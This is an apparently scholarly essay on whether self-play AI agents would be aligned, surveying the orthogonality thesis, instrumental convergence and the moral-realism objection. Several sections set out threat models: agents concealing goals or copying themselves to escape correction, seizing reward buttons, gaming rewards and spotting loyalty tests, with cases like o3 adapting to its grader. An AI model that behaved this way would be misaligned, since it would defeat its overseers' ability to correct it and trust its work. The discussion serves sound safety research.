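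The thesis therefore supports the argument less than one might expect. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Becoming certain of premise 4 would raise this only to about 41%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who doubts the conclusion would probably learn more by examining the other four premises.

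### From the game to the real world

There is little evidence that self-play alone produces widely useful abilities, because the self-play systems with broad abilities all started from human text.

People who expect more from self-play often point to evolution. Natural selection favored little except leaving descendants, and competition between organisms kept making that harder, much as a game-playing program faces a harder opponent as its copy improves. This process produced, among other things, a species that can do mathematics. But in the discussion under Byrnes's post, one commenter estimated that evolution took the equivalent of at least 10⁴² computer operations, which is far out of practical reach. Byrnes replied that the better comparison is with what one person learns in a lifetime, which he thinks takes quite modest computing power.

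Byrnes's comparison suggests that a much more efficient learning algorithm is possible, though he says nobody has invented one. The comparison also leaves out culture. A child learns from adults who already have language and arithmetic, whereas the first anatomically modern humans lived for thousands of generations without writing or science. A system that learned only from copies of itself might have to reinvent all of this, and a company that could train on human text instead would have little reason to wait for it to do so.

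Premise 1 is most likely to come true if developers train a model on human text and then improve it by self-play. The evidence that self-play can produce broad abilities is strongest for these systems, which are the least like AlphaZero. But a model that starts from human text also picks up human habits and concerns, which makes premise 3 less secure.

Premise 2 is easier to accept, partly because choosing the scoring rule gives designers less control than it seems to over what self-play rewards. In hide-and-seek, locking up the ramps helped the hiders only because the seekers had learned to climb them. When many agents compete, much of their most intelligent behaviour may be useful only because of what the others do, and a designer can choose the game and the scoring without foreseeing that behaviour.

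### AlphaZero's small world

AlphaZero looks like a counterexample to premise 3. It plays Go very well but makes no plans to prevent people from switching it off, even though being switched off during a game would stop it from winning.

AlphaZero's search considers only legal moves, and its network takes in only the state of the game, so it can't consider bribing a referee or detect that an engineer is about to unplug it. Within the game, AlphaZero arguably has a goal, because it predicts where moves will lead and picks those that lead to wins. But this goal doesn't cover anything outside the game. If someone connected the program to a robot arm, it couldn't represent what the arm could do, let alone use it to win.

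AlphaZero therefore shows that self-play and superhuman planning are not enough for premise 3. The agent would need a much more open-ended environment, in which it learned how its actions affect people, money and computers. Hide-and-seek was a small step in this direction because its agents learned to use tools in a simulated physical world, but that world contained no researchers, so the agents could not learn to outwit them.

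The agent would also need to give weight to rewards far in the future. The discount factor γ sets this weight by multiplying a reward's value once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its full value, so the agent has almost no reason to spend 100 steps gathering resources. If γ is 0.999, the same reward counts for about 90%, and long preparation can be worthwhile.

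Designers could keep the agent's horizon short. Byrnes agrees that rewarding an assistant only for improving its user's fitness over the next hour might remove its motive for grand schemes. He points out that other researchers at DeepMind, where Silver then worked, had been studying such a method, called MONA, because they saw plans that people can't understand as a hazard. Silver and Sutton see such plans as one of the main benefits of learning from experience. Byrnes thinks both views are right, and that an agent without long-term goals would probably never match human abilities in general.

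Finally, the agent would have to know facts about its own situation, such as that it is a program and that people can retrain it. AlphaZero has no access to such facts, but a pretrained language model can learn them from text. In the experiment by Højmark's group, copies of o3 behaved differently depending on what they had learned about their grader's preferences.

Even an agent with all of this might acquire a bundle of habits and aversions instead of a goal. A commenter on Byrnes's post raised this possibility and noted that many human values seem to be like this. Byrnes replied that an agent could be equally callous whether it was thinking about its reward or found callousness natural. That may be true in familiar situations, but premise 3 requires an agent that pursues something competently in unfamiliar ones, and a bundle of habits may not be enough for that. In CoinRun, a trained agent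 could keep an unwanted goal in new levels of the same game, but moving to a new level is a much smaller change than moving from a game to the world.

### Why Byrnes expects indifference

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI will eventually learn mainly by reinforcement. Unlike them, he expects this to produce agents that cooperate while cooperation benefits them and turn on people as soon as it doesn't, unless someone invents a new technique to prevent this.

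Byrnes takes Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded rewards and asks how an agent could maximize them. An agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could force the user to exercise endlessly, or strap the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent whose reward depends on a Spanish exam five years away could bribe the examiner, or make copies of itself to earn or steal money in case money proved useful.

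Silver hopes that signs of human distress would make a paperclip maximizer change course. Byrnes replies that the agent could also reduce those signs by force, or by altering the people. He objects to the adjustable reward too, calling the proposal "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He imagines a system that weighs 100 measurements and changes the weights whenever the user presses a button marked "good" or "bad". He argues that if every set of weights rewards something terrible when an agent pursues it to the limit, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help.

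Byrnes claims that every set of weights is dangerous. He gives examples and challenges readers to propose a better set, but this doesn't prove the claim. The examples also assume an agent powerful enough to imprison its user. A weaker agent that tried the paint shaker would get caught, and the feedback would then work as Silver and Sutton intended.

An agent may also fail to pursue its reward at all. Many reinforcement learning systems choose plans using a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but they act on their learned estimate that taking it would be bad. Some people with alcoholism even change their own future rewards by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but a programmer who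 chose a reward to control an agent would not want the agent to do the same.

Byrnes uses Hume's distinction between facts and values to explain why the agent would be indifferent to people. Suppose a woman sees a man queuing for ice cream. She learns what he wants and how to get ice cream, but this gives her no reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. Similarly, an agent could learn exactly what people feel and want without caring about any of it, just as a hunter can try to work out what a deer is thinking without caring about its welfare.

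Most people aren't like this, and Byrnes thinks that's because their brains reward them directly for things like fitting in and being liked. An agent would need something similar in its reward, and nobody knows how to write it, though Byrnes has spent years studying how this part of the brain works. He believes there probably is a reward that would make a powerful agent kind, since humans learn by reinforcement and can be kind. But he claims designers won't find it by accident, which seems plausible for a reward based on winning games.

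### Why friendly chatbots may mislead

The obvious evidence against Byrnes's argument is that today's language models are mostly friendly. He largely accepts this, but he thinks they are friendly for a reason that won't apply to the agents he has in mind. Pretraining turns patterns in human text directly into the model's behaviour. If people write "thank you" after a favour, the model becomes more likely to write "thank you" in that context. People don't learn this way. They hear speech as sound and produce it by moving their own muscles, and they copy others only when they want to. A teenager who sees someone she despises riding a skateboard may become less likely to take up skateboarding.

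Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), turns this into a more general argument. If an AI can found companies or invent new sciences, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes knows of only two methods that work well. The AI can imitate skilled people, in which case it tends to copy their decency too, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He calls the second method consequentialism, meaning only a way of choosing actions, not the ethical theory of the same name. An AI that searches this way treats "it's bad to lie" as if it meant "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes doesn't object to this sort of ruthlessness in a chess program.

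Byrnes thinks language models owe most of their abilities to imitation. In an interview in early 2026, he cited a finding that models trained by reinforcement rarely reach an answer that the original model wouldn't have found within a thousand tries. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and pretraining supplies far more. But the evidence is mixed. Longer reinforcement training on unfamiliar tasks has produced solutions that the original model never reached, and developers have been giving reinforcement a larger role. If Byrnes is right about where the models' friendliness comes from, this trend should worry people who rely on it.

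He tests the limits of imitation with a thought experiment. Millions of AI systems are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and expected to invent whole new fields of knowledge, as humans did. They would have to keep changing their own parameters, and would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever got results, the influence of the original human text would gradually fade. For example, if each round of learning replaced 1% of what remained from pretraining, about 37% would be left after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000.

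Byrnes doubts that language models could ever do this, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that doubt. He thinks either another kind of AI will overtake them or someone will modify them to search for results, and he expects ruthless agents in both cases. A commenter on *sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, a later post by Byrnes, thinks the second route is quite plausible. The commenter expects that enough reinforcement on practical tasks would turn even networks built roughly like today's into dangerous agents.

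The best reply in the discussion of the ruthlessness argument is that developers need not let the friendliness fade. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that they could preserve a model's good character by training it for character throughout. The model could also check new ideas against its existing values, as people often do. Byrnes doubted that this would survive unlimited learning, and asked where the training data for it would come from.

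If character training makes up a fixed share of every round, as the commenter proposes, its influence need not shrink towards zero, which undermines the simple dilution argument. But nobody knows whether a fixed share would be enough when good character and good results conflict. One reason for doubt, given in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, is that training text contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so a model would have to extrapolate how a kind one behaves and might do so badly.

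### Whether debugging will keep working

When the boat in the racing game went round in circles, its designers could turn it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work for some time. In 2025 he predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 this way, without new ideas.

He thinks the loop will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as another obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home, an agent that expects its programmers to change its goals could hide those goals or copy itself to another computer. There might be warnings first, such as clumsy attempts at concealment, but developers would train these away and might then believe they had solved the problem.

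A commenter on his 2025 post was more hopeful. The commenter imagined a company that sets a million AIs to work as researchers, only for them to write papers that impress the grader but contain nothing true. These AIs couldn't speed up progress, the commenter argued. To build anything much more powerful, the company would first have to correct their goals so that they stopped gaming their rewards.

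Byrnes answered with a simple scheme in which the owner tells an AI to earn a billion dollars by honest means, and presses a reward button only once the money is in the bank and verification is complete. The AI might then be extremely useful without caring about its owner at all, until it could seize the button. The scheme requires an AI that can learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes regards this as an ordinary capabilities problem that someone will solve anyway. The commenter thought that if an AI could seize the button but left it alone for a year, that would be strong evidence that alignment was going well, and Byrnes agreed.

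They disagreed more about whether such an AI could help with safety research. Byrnes thinks it would learn to write whatever convinced the person with the button, and alignment experts have disagreed for years about which arguments are correct. The commenter thinks checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. It is much easier to check that a bank account holds a billion dollars than to get the money, but this seems much less true of a proposed method for controlling a superintelligence.

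Another commenter expected patches to work until AI reaches some level of ability and then fail, so the risk depends on when they fail. If they fail early, before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make any progress. If they fail late, AI systems may already have done much of the safety research. The danger is in between, when AI can make itself more capable but can't yet be relied on to make itself safe. For premise 5, asking when patches will fail is therefore more useful than asking whether debugging works. Another participant, however, doubted that companies would learn from early failures at all.

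Agents that continue to learn after release would be harder to test and align. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for doing so assume a single, unchanging model. A system that passed its tests in March could have different goals by June. Garfinkel's view that goals and abilities usually take shape together gives some reason to expect earlier warnings.

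### Rewarding cooperation

Since the trouble begins with a reward that ignores everyone else, designers could try changing the reward. One proposal, posted on an online forum, would train many agents with different goals and levels of intelligence, and reward them for cooperating with their equals and helping the weak. A simple way to do this is to add the other agents' rewards to each agent's own:

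total for agent *i* = *R*ᵢ + λ × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The constant λ determines how much weight the other players' rewards get. Adding their rewards doesn't work in a zero-sum game like chess, where the opponent's reward is −*R* if the player's own is *R*, so the player gets a total of (1 − λ)*R*. Raising λ toward 1 only shrinks this total, and when λ is 1 it is always zero, so the player can't learn from it.

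Designers would therefore need games in which everyone can gain. Suppose two agents can share some food and get 3 units each, or one can steal it and get 5 while the other gets nothing. A selfish agent steals. If λ, the weight an agent gives to the other's food, is 0.5, sharing is worth 4.5 to the agent and stealing is still worth 5. Sharing is better only when λ is above two thirds.

Such training would probably produce agents that help each other in the games, but it is harder to tell whether they would care about each other or help only because it benefited them. A critic of the proposal suggested giving the agents chances to betray one another during training. This would expose agents that helped only out of self-interest, until they learned to recognise the tests. Byrnes similarly argues that an agent that benefits from cooperating in 95% of situations won't necessarily cooperate in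 the other 5%.

The proposal's author argued that humans became fairly altruistic even though evolution rewarded altruism only weakly, so stronger rewards should work at least as well. Another commenter found this comparison alarming because most people have nothing against a given species of beetle but would destroy a nest that was in the way of something they wanted. An agent that cared about people only that much could still harm them when they were in its way. It would also have to extend its concern from simulated agents to humans, which is the same kind of leap that makes premise 3 uncertain.

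Cooperative self-play would bring the reward closer to human goals, which weakens premise 2. But the author expected the resulting agent to take control and share some of what it had with humans, and did not expect it to accept correction. If the training went slightly wrong, people would not be able to fix it afterward.

### Unaligned but not necessarily dangerous

An agent can be unaligned without being a threat to anyone. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its goals aren't quite what anyone wanted, but it might do no more harm than getting people to drink too much tea.

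The philosopher Thorstad argues that the usual case for existential risk conflates claims of very different strength. The weakest, which he calls Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that their success would permanently remove humanity's control over its future.

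Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals might pass up power for similar reasons. To argue that catastrophe would follow, one has to show that the agent would care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that it would accept this loss to get it.

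Thorstad doubts that the known failures of training are evidence of anything so extreme. The agent that hoarded keys was a very simple system, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He also told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave good moral reasons.

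This is modest evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation without acting on it. It also comes from the kind of system that Byrnes considers misleading. Thorstad's example is convincing partly because he has scruples about robbing banks. An agent trained only to win games would have none unless something in its training had supplied them.

His criticism of the mathematical arguments is more damaging. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that people often cite as evidence that AI will seek power. For example, suppose an agent can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off, and values each differently. If the values are shuffled at random, being switched off is best only 1% of the time, so for most assignments of values the agent would do better to stay on. Turner's group conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources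 at the expense of others.

In reply, Thorstad replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If there are 300 states in Dreamland and 99 outside it, the same reasoning implies that about 75% of agents would choose Dreamland. Engineers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would see all 300 states as much the same, but then we could no longer predict much about what agents will choose from the number of states.

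Thorstad also denies that shuffling values shows how an actual agent is likely to turn out. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he only narrowly avoided becoming one, because neither upbringing nor a training process assigns values at random.

Thorstad's objection doesn't undermine the argument about self-play, which concludes only that capable, unaligned agents could arise. It does mean that anyone who expects a disaster has to say which values the training would produce. Byrnes has at least a partial answer, since an agent that gives no weight to human interests would be severely misaligned by Thorstad's standard. But indifference alone doesn't show that a disaster would follow, because an agent that cared only about winning its current game of Go might have no use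 for anything people own.

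## The objection that great intelligence would bring good goals

Armstrong says it is instinctive to think that a smart enough AI would "figure out the right morality". If that is correct, greater ability would correct an agent's goals, and premise 4 of the self-play argument is false. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), suggest that people often make a similar assumption without stating it. Armstrong wanted his paper to make people who hold this view give positive arguments for it, and several writers have since tried.

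### Three premises

The strongest version of the objection has three premises:

- There are moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. This is moral realism.
- A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
- Grasping a moral truth moves any agent to act on it.

A superintelligence would then act morally whatever goals it started with, as long as its moral motivation outweighed its other motives. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

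The objection fails if any one of the premises is false. If there are no moral truths, the machine has none to discover. If there are moral truths but reasoning can't reach them, a brilliant machine could still know nothing about right and wrong. And if the machine could know them without caring about them, it might correctly conclude that taking a hospital apart for steel is wrong and do it anyway.

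Moral realism alone is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis, as Armstrong noted. A committed moral realist agreed in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion about existential risk, arguing that the thesis has no bearing on which ethical beliefs an intelligent system would hold. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic that moral realism would lead humans and AI to agree, but notes that agents can break moral rules, unlike physical laws.

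*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* replaces the certainties with tendencies. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that these tend to improve their goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It concedes that this doesn't refute the weak form of the thesis, because a superintelligent agent without moral goals would be unlikely but still possible.

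This version is easier to defend, but an effect that depends on two imperfect tendencies is weaker than either. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals. If intelligence affects goals only through those beliefs, then in the simplest model its correlation with good goals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Intelligence would then account for only about 6% of the variation in how good goals are, which wouldn't make any particular superintelligence likely to be good.

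Even if all three premises are true, people might not like the result. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. *Against Coercion* likewise accepts that such a machine would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to, so it might be moral without being aligned by Christiano's definition.

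### Universalist and ordinary internalism

The premise about motivation is a form of internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines the usual version as the view that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be wrong necessarily has at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think someone could fully understand and sincerely accept that stealing is wrong without feeling any reluctance to steal.

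The objection needs the stronger claim that, by the definition of rightness, knowing what is right must motivate any being. Arbital calls this view universalist moral internalism, having found no standard name for it. Modern philosophers more often seem to hold that a speaker who calls something right is partly claiming that it motivates her.

Suppose Ann says that eating meat is wrong and then cheerfully orders a steak. An ordinary internalist can conclude that she didn't sincerely mean it. This changes how we describe Ann but gives her no reason to change her order, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A universalist has to say that anyone who understood why eating meat was wrong, even a paperclip maximizer, would feel some reluctance to eat it, which contradicts the thesis.

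Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who meet certain conditions. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) describes versions that require the person to be psychologically normal or practically rational. A severely depressed man, for example, might judge that he ought to visit a sick friend and feel no urge to go. A machine might not meet the condition either, in which case it could make moral judgements without being motivated by them.

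Dung cites a 2020 survey to show that the objection has respectable premises. About 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey didn't ask about the universalist version.

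### An essay that gives the thesis even odds

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 forum essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes the best-known informal case for the objection. He gives the thesis about a 50% chance of being true and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%, so he doesn't dismiss the danger.

He begins with Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays. He argues that a fully rational man would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Similarly, he argues, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would recognise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

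One critic replied that Parfit's man isn't missing any information, so extra intelligence wouldn't help him. His preference may well be irrational, but we can't assume that an intelligent agent would be rational in this sense without assuming the conclusion.

The essay's reply is that reasoning ability is general. A genius who is right about everything except evolution is conceivable but unlikely, because whatever made her good at other subjects would lead her to the truth about evolution too. A machine able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that no bachelor is married. We learn such facts by reasoning rather than observation, and on this view there is no reason the machine would fail to work out the moral facts as well.

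The best response came from a fellow moral realist, who pointed out that careful reasoning rules out a married bachelor because the idea is contradictory, but a false moral view need not contain a contradiction. He compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a consistent outlook. Reasoning moves a thinker towards the nearest centre, and nothing distinguishes the true centre from the others. Another commenter compared this to geometry, where people thought for centuries that Euclid's assumption about parallel lines was the only possible one, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it.

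The author answered that reasoning not only makes beliefs consistent but also lets us grasp new truths directly. This is probably the main point of disagreement. If there is an ability to perceive moral truths that improves along with skill at physics and planning, the premise about discovery is plausible. But it would need to be the same ability we use for physics and planning, or at least one that a machine can't easily lack. The essay gives little evidence for that beyond the author's own sense of having grasped such truths.

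Another commenter raised a dilemma about human intelligence. If ordinary people are intelligent enough to see the moral truths, it is odd that they disagree so much. If they aren't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a superintelligence shared the author's values. The dilemma isn't decisive, since people could be partly right, but it makes the objection less comforting, because the less we trust our own moral views, the less we can predict what a machine with better ones would do.

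The essay's arithmetic also has a problem. Its author gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true. He then argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it would not be bad if everyone died. He gives this argument a 50% chance of success and raises his probability for realism to 92.5%. But this argument can at most give people a reason to act as if there were moral truths. It doesn't make moral truths more likely to exist, and a machine can't discover truths that don't exist. With realism at 85%, the other two premises would need a joint probability of about 59% for the objection to have a 50% chance of succeeding.

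The human evidence is mixed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, observes that few first-rate scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg among the exceptions. Critics pointed to psychopaths, who may understand moral rules and not care about them. They also argued that learning improves people by informing values they already have. A child who doesn't want to hurt others may stop stealing when she learns that it hurts the victim, but the lesson wouldn't change a child who doesn't care.

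The author replied that even intelligent psychopaths care about their own suffering, so intelligence might at least lead a machine to value its own pleasure. That would do little to protect anyone else. One commenter asked whether a paperclip maximizer capable of pleasure would feel it only while making paperclips. The author thought it would alter itself to feel more pleasure, and that even a world of paperclips might be good overall if it made the machine happy enough.

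Aaronson's position is more modest. He imagines a paperclip maximizer that masters moral philosophy to deceive people better but never uses it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." His position is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, but it counts against the assumption that building an intelligent machine would obviously produce one like this.

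### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung defends the thesis against two arguments. One is that moral thinking and intelligence depend on each other. The philosopher Peter Railton, for instance, cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence have a common root. If they do, engineers might be unable to remove one without badly damaging the other.

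Dung replies that this misreads the thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what it ought to do, and write the best ethics papers, while wanting only paperclips. It usually wouldn't want to change its goals either, just as Gandhi wouldn't want to take a pill that would make him want to murder people.

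People sometimes revise their final goals, so Dung needs to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that humans' only final goals may be basic drives, such as breathing and eating, which nobody revises. This is hard to reconcile with hunger strikers, who let a moral or political aim override the drive to eat. His better suggestion is that humans and machines may differ because the training of many AI systems may fix their goals by a process independent of their reasoning.

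Dung's reply is effective against the claim that moral knowledge would change a machine's goals. It is less effective against Railton, who writes of agents being "appropriately responsive" to moral considerations, which seems to involve more than giving correct answers. Railton suggests that agents might acquire good motives as they become intelligent. He doesn't claim that they must, so his suggestion is compatible with the weak form of the thesis.

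Dung also considers the argument from realism and internalism. To make his task harder, he grants strong internalism, on which every sincere moral judgement motivates. He then describes an amoralist, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they are really making moral judgements. On one account, when the professor calls something wrong, she means only that other people call it "wrong".

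The same applies to a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows this to happen and implies only that the machine wasn't sincere, which Dung calls "not comforting."

His reply shows that the objection depends on two meanings of "grasping a moral truth". If grasping it means being able to work out what is right and explain why, intelligence may well be enough, but an amoralist can do that too. If grasping it includes caring about it, then it does guarantee some motivation, but intelligence may not be enough to grasp it. A defender of the objection therefore has to show that nobody can understand a moral truth intellectually without caring about it, which is the universalist claim again.

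Dung also offers tentative evidence for the thesis. Developers train most leading AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, and a system can become excellent at maximizing almost any reward, provided the reward isn't too rare to learn from. Even a large model capable of sophisticated processing can learn to maximize something as simple as a game score. If the reward determines the system's final goal, goals and ability are already independent in these systems.

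That condition is doubtful, because a reward doesn't reliably become the agent's goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, were rewarded for touching a coin but learned to run right. Still, this result gives the objection little support, because the agents became skilful while pursuing something nobody wanted. Dung leaves open whether many different rewards could produce the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence. If only a few could, they would indirectly limit its goals. He also doubts that his reasoning extends to systems trained purely by imitation, since some philosophers think these can't have goals.

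### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it can support the usual argument for existential risk. That argument combines the thesis with a second premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that each is about a different kind of intelligence.

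The orthogonality premise is true of instrumental intelligence, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. An adult playing chess with a small child can look beyond the game. She may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or she may stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon compare the two abilities to those of a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out which problem needs solving and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

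A machine that escaped human control would need to be more like the general. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect such a program to have thoughts like "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a machine that can step back far enough to have the first thought couldn't also have the second.

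Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. Its defenders could claim that no goal is better than any other, so the machine could not discover that its goal was wrong. Or they could claim that the machine might see that its goal was wrong but lack the motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon think either claim would need its own defence. Dung's paper, published three years later, in effect defends the second.

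Häggström answers by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything a human can, including the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to accept that idea. The Go program could consider the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim may be false. If it means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program might accept the claim and carry on as before, because its goal is to win at Go.

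Häggström then applies the argument from reflective stability to a paperclip maximizer that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It judges each goal only by how many paperclips would result, so it nearly always keeps its own. The exceptions are mostly bargains, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer agrees to care about ecosystems instead.

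The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips. The goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later admitted that this reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal, which is what the objection denies.

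*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also questions whether the machine has any instrumental reason to keep its goal. Even if it has none, it could lose its goal without acquiring a better one. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that a pure egoist might want to remain an egoist even if moral realism were true.

In the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a commenter offered a counterexample. He imagined learning that his whole world was a simulation in which everyone else was an unconscious character, and that the real human race was in prison and would be tortured forever unless White won a certain game of Go. He would bribe and deceive the characters without guilt, and he would dismiss the idea that anything mattered more than the game. He would still have his general intelligence, and he would use all of it to win at Go. His reasons are human ones, but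 the example shows that an agent can reflect as much as it likes on whether a task is worth doing and still choose to pursue it.

Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to outwit humanity would probably be able to think about ethics. Their challenge also requires that this reflection change what the machine wants, in a direction that is good for people. In the discussion, they said they assume only that the results of reflection are "not random". A critic answered that a predictable result could still be terrible, for example if machines reliably concluded that humans had enslaved them. Another commenter described an American and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent. Each might stay loyal to his own country, because the loyalty came from his history and not from an argument.

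Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one clear final goal. A trained agent might instead have several vague, conflicting goals, as people do. No single standard would then favor keeping them all, so reflection could change the agent a great deal. Häggström also allows for an intermediate possibility, that reflection leads to one of several stable goals depending on where the agent starts. Designers would then have to start it near a good one. An agent that started elsewhere could still settle on a bad goal, so Müller and Cannon's point about two kinds of intelligence doesn't remove the risk.

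### Defining intelligence to exclude bad goals

A simpler way to reject the thesis is to define intelligence to include having reasonable goals. Philosophers call a definition "thick" when it combines description and evaluation. On a thick definition, a paperclip maximizer isn't intelligent however well it plans, and no intelligent agent has absurd goals.

Arbital replies, much as Bostrom does, that calling a machine "intelligent" doesn't affect what it can do. Its example is a machine able to build Dyson spheres, which surround a star to collect its energy. If that machine had the goal of making paperclips, people would be in the same danger whether or not they called it intelligent. Someone who prefers the thick definition can restate the thesis with another word, such as "capability", without changing the argument for risk.

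The same reply applies to the claim that a paperclip maximizer couldn't "truly understand" morality. Arbital describes a hypothetical one that can predict with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about right and wrong, and whose supposed lack of understanding never leads it to make a mistake. It may not truly understand morality, but pointing this out wouldn't help anyone stop it.

A thick definition of intelligence, one that includes having sensible goals, could still reflect a real discovery. If machines with absurd goals always turned out to be worse engineers, there would be a good reason to treat sensible goals as part of intelligence, much as doctors group several symptoms into one disease when they find a common cause. But someone would first have to establish such a connection. Müller and Cannon at least try to, arguing that a machine can't be powerful enough to escape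 control without an ability that also lets it question its goals.

### Would a self-play agent have moral concepts?

If all three premises of the objection were true, premise 4 of the self-play argument would be false for any agent intelligent enough to discover the moral truths. A company could train an agent only on competition, and the agent would eventually correct its goals. But an agent trained without human data may never acquire the concepts it would need to discover those truths.

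*The domain of orthogonality* gives the best reason to think that great intelligence would bring good goals. To harm people on a large scale, an agent would usually have to predict how they would try to stop it, which depends partly on their morals. An agent that couldn't tell a promise from a threat would be bad at negotiating and even worse at deceiving people. If human morality reflects real moral truths, and if learning these truths motivates an agent to act on them, then an agent that knew enough to defeat people would no longer want to.

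The essay calls this claim optimistic and notes several gaps in it. An agent might not need to predict people if its plan was too subtle for anyone to notice, if the plan's effects appeared only when it was too late to respond, or if the agent was too powerful for human resistance to matter. Even if predicting people did require implicit knowledge of morality, that knowledge might not motivate the agent to act morally.

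AlphaZero has no use for even a basic notion of fairness, because nothing in chess depends on what anyone deserves. Other kinds of self-play could produce something closer to morality. A commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that morality is what it feels like from the inside to belong to a social species, whose members must treat one another decently for their group to survive. Agents that trained in large groups, with repeated chances to trade and cheat, might develop rules about fairness. Those rules would at first cover only the other agents, and the commenter asks whether an AI would count humans as part of its group.

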